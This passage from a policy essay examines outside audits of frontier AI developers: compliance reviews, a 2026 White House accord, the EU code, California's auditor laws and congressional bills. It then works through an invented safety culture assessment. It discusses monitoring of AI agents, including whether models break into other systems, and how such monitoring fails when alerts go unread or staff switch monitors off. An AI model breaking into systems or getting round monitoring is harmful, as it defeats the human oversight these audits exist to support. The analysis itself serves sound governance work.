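Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose a narrower check in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, in which an outside party assesses whether a company follows its own safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do about them. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025. An adequacy review instead assesses whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, would keep the risks acceptably low.

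Suppose a framework promises to test how well every new model can help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards to any that scores above 80%. A company that runs the test and follows the rule complies with the framework. An adequacy reviewer would ask whether the questions resemble the problems a real attacker faces, and whether a model that scores 70% is already dangerous.

Compliance is easier to judge, but only if the promises are specific. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, described its own risk thresholds as "speculative". Anthropic's 2025 policy said the company "may" ask outside experts for advice before making final decisions, so it would comply whether or not it asked. Reviewers can translate a framework into a list of controls, such as a rule that two people must approve any copying of a model, and check each one. Homewood and colleagues also want companies to write down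 what will trigger each action. But a company that expects a compliance review has a reason to keep its promises vague, since it can't break them. Compliance reviews therefore need to be paired with an adequacy review or a minimum standard for the framework.

No single kind of firm is well suited to compliance reviews of frontier AI developers. The four largest accounting firms have extensive experience of such reviews but know little about frontier AI. Organisations such as METR and Apollo know the technology but, as of 2025, had never done one. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two.

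They also describe three levels of ambition for a review. In the "minimalist" version, an accounting firm reads public documents and organisation charts. The company then announces that a review took place and does not delay any work, whatever the result. Outsiders would learn almost nothing. In the "comprehensive" version, accountants and technical experts also examine staff practice and technical systems every year. The company publishes a summary and delays certain work until it complies in the most important areas.

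Even then, employees may hold back. They may fear retaliation, own shares that will rise if a model is released on time, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Homewood and colleagues sensibly recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys and protection for whistleblowers. They also suggest bonuses for compliance, which are riskier because a bonus that depends on a clean review gives staff another reason to hide a violation. For this reason, California's refinery assessors must check whether bonus schemes discourage reporting.

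### What the industry prefers

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of frontier AI developers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outsiders can complement a company's own safety work but not replace it. They can confirm the company's results, test its models with different methods, or supply expertise it lacks. The developer decides when to bring them in and how deeply they look. They should receive "only the minimum information necessary", and the company should protect training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

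These assessments mostly cover models, and the report excludes wider auditing and legal compliance. Outsiders may review the company's argument that a model is safe, but the Frontier Model Forum accepts that documents show how a safeguard should work, not how it performs in practice. For example, an assessor who sees only those documents would not find out if staff were ignoring alarms.

The industry is right that few organisations can do this work securely and that results are hard to compare without common standards. Limiting access also reduces the damage if an assessor leaks something. But nobody can say in advance how much access is the minimum needed to find a problem the company hasn't noticed. *Frontier AI Auditing* would instead let auditors widen an inquiry as they learn more.

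### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
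2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Sending the auditor's report to directors is a good idea because the managers who run the controls then can't keep a bad result to themselves. But the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can choose its own auditor and negotiate access. The auditor's task, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, is to check whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is a question of compliance. If a company intends to review 1% of its agents' sessions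 and does so, the control is operating as intended, even if 1% is far too few.

On 3 December the companies agreed on a timetable with administration officials. By the end of the month, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its controls, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. The auditors will start work up to a month before they have a minimum standard to audit against. Companies rushing to meet the December deadline will also find it easiest to hire firms they already know.

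The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. The text states that it may later make sense to turn the commitments into law. The administration had taken a somewhat more active approach in June, when Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026)).

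### The European code of practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also voluntary, but developers have a stronger reason to follow it because companies that sign and comply with it are presumed to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, many developers had signed by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

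Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release, unless they can't find qualified evaluators or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The first exception is understandable when so few evaluators exist, but a company that searches half-heartedly may end up with none.

The code also commits signatories to promote a healthy "risk culture". One sign it suggests is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. Such a survey is closer to a safety culture assessment than anything in the Accord. But the outside evaluators test models rather than culture, so a company can run the survey and interpret the results itself, as Bechtel did for years at Hanford.

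### California regulates the auditors

California's rules matter well beyond the state because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to the state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). State law already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who might check whether developers comply.

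Senate Bill 813 lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in AI risks. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to hire one. An organisation may accept payment from a developer at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Each organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in its funding, but not on its findings at particular companies. The agency must develop procedures for suspending organisations that have conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

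The companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI laws must register. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for the same matters at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The public can report misconduct by an auditor, and the state can remove offenders from the register.

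Lawmakers weakened both bills before passing them. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The final law only stops them from seeking or accepting one during the audit (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)). An auditor can therefore write a lenient report and apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends.

Legislators removed a proposed state commission on AI standards from SB 813. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed that change but still considered a state framework for auditors premature. An earlier version would also have let courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified at the time of the harm, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Dropping that presumption was wise, because a similar rule for dams would have given Vale an advantage in court for finding an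 auditor willing to sign. Under the final law, the fact that an audit took place is relevant in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it.

California is willing to make audits compulsory in other areas of AI law. Another new law, SB 1119, requires companies that run companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits (Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*).

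Nine days after signing the two auditor laws, Newsom ordered the agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 2027. He also asked experts whether frontier developers should have to host auditors on site (Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, are still only proposals, but they go much further than the laws. The state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and use, and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)).

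### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress had made three major proposals by 4 December, including Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

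The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would be much closer to bank examiners than METR is. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it quickly, only private evaluators would be doing this work until mid-2028 or later.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor? | What access is guaranteed? | Who reads the report? | What follows a bad one? |
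|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company | None specified | A committee of the company's board | The committee should see that the company fixes the problem |
| EU code | The company | Enough to test the model | The company and the EU's AI Office | The European Commission can penalise breaches of the AI Act |
| California's two laws | The company, if it wants an audit | None specified | The company | No automatic penalty |
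| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | Evaluators work inside the company | The government | The regulator could block a dangerous model |

### Private auditors or government inspectors?

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision. They doubt that governments alone would have enough technical staff or could keep up with the industry. Private firms can pay higher salaries and try different methods, and a company operating in several countries might be able to use one audit in all of them. A supervisor could test an auditor's work by giving a second team the same access and comparing the results.

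But supervising auditors is harder when there are very few of them. In January 2026, perhaps a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. Withdrawing accreditation from one large organisation might remove much of the country's capacity, and everyone involved would know this. A supervisor that only reads reports may also lose the ability to recognise a bad one, as the Chemical Safety Board feared would happen offshore.

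Government inspectors have legal powers that private auditors lack. They can demand documents and return uninvited, and they don't need to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access. Governments can also hire experts. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. That made it considerably larger than METR and gave it far more resources than its American counterpart.

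Public inspectors have weaknesses too. FAA managers overruled the agency's experts to help Boeing, and in 2026 the NRC's commissioners cut safety inspections by more than a third. A government that wants its country's companies to win a technological race may not welcome a report that would slow them down. Governments have also published little about their evaluations of AI models, whereas METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic.

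The strongest arguments for government audits concern access and enforcement, but private auditors may have more of the specialist skills. A regulator could therefore assign private auditors to each developer, pay them from a levy, and keep enough inspectors of its own to repeat part of their work. This would resemble the NRC's system for failing plants, except that the company would not choose the assessor. In a culture assessment, employees could also speak to someone who cannot penalise their employer.

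## A safety culture assessment of an AI developer, worked through

Assessors examining an AI developer's culture would have little earlier work to build on, since Brundage and colleagues knew of no such outside assessment in January 2026. Most of the public evidence comes from people who have resigned and from an index that grades companies partly on how they treat whistleblowers.

### Two resignations and a grade

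Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In posts that reached more than 100 million people, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He had spent three years as a researcher at the two companies but joined Anthropic only that year. insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that he considered Anthropic's efforts sincere. He objected that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

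Neither company had replied when Fortune published its story, although Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly said Coxon was correct. Hubinger said the company was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. It is a good sign that a senior employee felt able to say this in public, but it doesn't show whether a junior engineer could criticise a manager's deadline.

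David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. He had helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, so he was well placed to see how the company weighed safety against deadlines. The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes his complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. In an interview carried by WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that trying out models in public had worked for chatbots but was not rigorous enough for agents that act in the world. He wanted redundancy like that at airports, where one tired mechanic's mistake does not cause a crash.

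OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. An assessor could check this by asking for a list of the pauses that shows who requested each one and how long it lasted.

Two resignations are weak evidence about the views of thousands of employees. People who resign in protest probably feel more strongly than most of their colleagues, while some who stay may agree with them but need the salary. Outsiders could see the same two resignations whether 20 colleagues shared the worries or 2,000 did.

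The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, recruited seven outside experts to grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For governance and accountability, they gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+, Alibaba Cloud a D-, and the other four companies failing grades.

Each of these grades combines a company's legal structure, the openness and quality of its whistleblowing policy, and its record of treating people who speak up. Reviewers chose how to weight these factors. If a reviewer gave equal weight to an A for legal structure and an F for the treatment of whistleblowers, the company would get a C, the same grade as a company with a C on both.

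The reviewers' comments are more informative. They thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not lived up to their whistleblowing policies, and criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They disagreed about how to treat companies with no reported retaliation, which is understandable because employees may have had nothing to complain about or been too afraid to complain.

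The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the resignations and the dismissals at OpenAI. Five of the nine companies answered its survey, but the survey went to the companies rather than to a sample of their staff, so the answers describe official policy. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture.

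### Choosing the team

The company in this example and all its figures are invented. It employs 4,000 people, including a safety group of 60 who test models and advise on releases. An outside body picks the assessors and pays them from a fixed fee the company provided in advance.

Eight assessors vote on the findings:

- Four specialists in organisational culture, one of whom leads the team while another runs the survey.
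- Three AI researchers from universities, nonprofits or government institutes. They own no shares in AI developers and have no job applications pending at one.
- A safety manager from another high-hazard industry, such as nuclear power or aviation.

A culture specialist and an AI researcher conduct each interview together. If an engineer says a test was too easy, the researcher can judge whether that is true, and the specialist can ask why nobody objected.

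The safety manager won't know how to train a model, but has probably seen a crew grow used to an alarm that keeps going off. Robinson wants AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. The safety manager may expect written procedures for everything, including research whose next step nobody can predict, but the AI researchers can object if so.

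Employees also elect a liaison, who arranges access, explains jargon and corrects factual errors but has no vote. To protect confidentiality, the liaison leaves the room whenever the assessors discuss what people told them.

### Interviews and documents

The team wants to interview a tenth of the staff, as the NRC does. A random tenth would include only about six members of the safety group. If five people in that group knew that a manager had hidden a test result, the sample would miss all five about 59% of the time. The team therefore interviews the whole safety group and all the senior managers, and draws names at random from everyone else.

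| Group | People | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Safety group | 60 | 60 |
| Research and model training | 900 | 100 |
| Product engineering | 1,200 | 80 |
| Security and computing | 340 | 50 |
| Sales, finance, legal, policy and personnel | 1,460 | 70 |
| Executives and heads of department | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 4,000 | 400 |

They add 32 people drawn at random from those who left in the past two years. Four pairs, each doing four interviews a day, can finish all 432 in 27 working days. Interviewing the whole safety group also protects its members, because a manager learns nothing from seeing one of them go into an interview.

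The assessors can't simply add up the answers, because the safety group provides 15% of the staff interviews but makes up 1.5% of the company. If half the safety group and a tenth of everyone else were afraid to raise concerns, 16% of the interviewees would be afraid, but only 10.6% of the staff.

The interviewers ask staff about specific events, such as the last time they tried to delay a release and what their manager did. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recommends that organisations accept and reward "curmudgeons", people who habitually find fault. Interviewers can ask who plays that part on each team and whether it has hurt their career.

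The team holds the interviews away from the office and keeps its notes off the company's systems. Before the first interview, the company waives any confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement that would stop current or former employees from talking to the assessors. It does this in writing because few employees would rely on a spoken assurance after the dismissals at OpenAI.

The assessors spend other days on documents. For each of the last ten releases, they compare how much testing time the safety group requested with how much it got. Suppose the group asked for 20 working days each time, received nine on average, and got a release date moved once. Robinson's complaint about OpenAI would then apply to this company too, and the evidence would not depend on how anyone felt.

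The assessors also need the date when staff first used each model internally. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI's external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. They also criticised OpenAI for allowing its leaders to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At the invented company, the assessors ask for every case in which leaders rejected safety advice. Finding none would not be reassuring by itself, because advisers may have stopped recommending anything that leaders would reject.

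### What the silent third may think

All 4,000 employees receive an anonymous survey, and 2,600 (65%) respond, a rate within the range the NRC expects for an electronic survey. Of the respondents, 260 (10%) say they are afraid to raise safety concerns. The company would probably like to report that 90% of its employees feel safe raising them.

But 1,400 people did not answer. If none of them is afraid, the true share is 260 out of 4,000, or 6.5%. If all of them are, it is 1,660 out of 4,000, or 41.5%. In general, if a share *r* of staff respond and a share *p* of respondents are afraid, the true figure lies between

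*rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*)

The gap between the two limits is 1 − *r*, here 35 percentage points, however many people work at the company. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey cannot show where in the range the true figure lies. Frightened people may be the least willing to answer, or people with no complaints may not bother.

To narrow the range, the assessors draw 200 of the 1,400 silent employees at random and offer each a short private call. They know whom to call because every employee received a single-use link, and the survey specialist kept the list of used links separate from the answers. Suppose 160 people take the call, and 40 of them say they are afraid. Any number of the 40 who don't take the call could also be afraid, so the share of the sample that is afraid is between 20% and 40%.

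| Evidence | Lowest share of all staff | Highest share of all staff |
|---|---|---|
| Survey alone | 6.5% | 41.5% |
| Survey and follow-up calls | 13.5% | 20.5% |
| The same, allowing for chance in the draw | About 12% | About 23% |

The company's 10% is now below the whole range. Without the calls, the team would have needed a 93% response rate, or another 1,120 responses, to reduce the gap to seven points. Money is therefore better spent on following up with a small random sample than on sending everyone a fourth reminder.

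These limits assume that people tell the truth. An employee who is afraid to raise concerns may also be afraid to admit it in a survey, so the true figure could be higher than 41.5%.

### Small groups and anonymity

The company-wide figure can also hide a serious problem in the safety group. Suppose 39 of its 60 members answer the survey and 12 of them (31%) are afraid, while the share among everyone else who answered is below 10%. Because 21 members did not answer, the true share in the safety group could be from 20% to 55%, which is another reason to interview them all.

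Reporting this result could reveal how individuals answered. The assessors adopt the Baker Panel's minimum of 15 people per group, but this is not enough if the reported groups overlap. If the assessors report that 12 of 39 respondents in the safety group are afraid, and that 8 of 35 are afraid in its three largest teams combined, a manager can subtract to find that all four respondents in the remaining team are afraid. The assessors must therefore leave out the second figure, even though it covers more than 15 people.

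Written comments can also reveal who wrote them, since colleagues may recognise a phrase or a complaint, and a company that builds language models has the tools to compare writing styles. So the assessors paraphrase comments and never give the company the originals.

### What differs from a nuclear plant

A nuclear plant can borrow reviewers from many other operators, while an AI developer's closest peers work for its direct rivals. A rival's engineer would recognise a shortcut quickly but would also learn when the next model is due. The engineer might be too lenient, which is the usual risk in peer review, or too harsh on a competitor. Leaving rivals out avoids these problems, but the team may then have no one who has recently trained a model on this scale. Someone who left a rival more than a year ago and has sold their shares could fill the gap.

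Independent AI experts are scarce, but a culture assessment needs fewer of them than a technical audit does. Fifteen AI researchers, working with other assessors, could cover five companies at the same time. Most of the other assessors could come from fields that have done such assessments for longer.

Trade secrets are also easier to protect than in an audit of models, because the assessors need to know that a manager shortened a test, not how the model works. The company may black out technical details in documents, but not dates, job titles or decisions. If the assessors suspect the company has blacked out too much, one of the AI researchers reads the original in a secure room. Release dates can be secret too, so the team may have to wait for a launch before publishing some findings.

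Employees who own shares have a financial motive to stay silent, which a survey question about fear would miss. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Fortune. An employee who owns $2 million in shares and thinks a delayed launch would lower the price by 5% would expect to lose $100,000 by raising a concern that delays the launch, even if every manager welcomed it. The assessors should therefore ask separately whether speaking up would cost people money. They can then compare the answers of large and small shareholders, provided each group is big enough.

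Rapid hiring can also make an AI company's assessment out of date. If the company grows from 4,000 to 6,000 people in the year after the survey while 400 of the original employees leave, 40% of its staff will have joined since the survey. The NRC's twelve-month limit would be too long for such a company. A short survey every quarter, with extra interviews after a serious incident or a reorganisation, would keep the results more current.

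The industry also has no agreed standard of good practice, such as how many days of testing a new model needs or who should be able to stop a training run. The NRC's traits are a reasonable starting point, since leaders' decisions and freedom to raise concerns matter in any dangerous business. The assessors can also compare the company's conduct with its own promises and with what its safety staff asked for. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is so novel that safety has to be reinvented. They list warning signs that safety researchers know from earlier disasters, including constant rush, weak internal controls and cultures of "no bad news". Assessors can look for these without waiting for an AI standard.

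Work done by AI agents is the least familiar problem. An agent's answers to the survey questions would be poor evidence about whether the company welcomes criticism, because the company trained it. The assessors should instead examine the people who give agents their permissions and handle the alerts that agents set off. Suppose the monitoring system produces 10,000 alerts a week and the company employs two people who can each read 500. The decision to hire only two people leaves 90% of the alerts unread, even though nobody chose to ignore them. Agents also reduce the number of human witnesses. If a manager tells five engineers to skip a check, one of them may mention it in an interview, but an instruction to five agents may be recorded only in a log, so the assessors need to read a random sample of those logs.

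### Can anyone assess a culture?

Kroll and colleagues argue that safety emerges from the way people, machines, incentives and institutions interact. Accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, so a company cannot become safe by adding one more component. They are also wary of "symbolic compliance" and of standards that companies can easily game. They mainly criticize technical fixes and audits of models, but the same argument applies to a culture assessment. A company cannot simply add a good culture, and an annual assessment could itself become symbolic compliance.

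Scores are especially open to this criticism. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients had received less care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. The share of staff who say they are afraid is also a stand-in. If the board asked for it to be cut from 10% to 5%, managers could deal with the causes or let their teams know which answer would please the board, and the score would fall either way.

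The objection is a good reason not to give the company a score or a certificate. But assessors don't have to measure the whole culture to discover that people are keeping quiet about a danger. Before the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk from its rubber seals. Private interviews might not have saved the shuttle, but they are a sensible way to look for that kind of knowledge. Hanford's "clean-out-your-drawers" exercise brought unreported problems to light, and running it required no theory of culture.

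Suppose the 60 interviews in the safety group produce 14 concerns that nobody had formally reported. The AI researchers investigate each one and find that five are already fixed, six are minor, and three are serious, including a monitoring system that staff switch off during busy training runs. Fixing those three would be worthwhile even if the assessors were wrong about everything else at the company.

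It would not remove whatever had kept people quiet, though. The assessors should return after a year, ask again for unreported concerns, and check whether the people known to have spoken up got the same raises and promotions as their colleagues. If they find as many serious concerns as before, employees probably still don't trust the normal channels, even if the company has fixed every fault on the first list.
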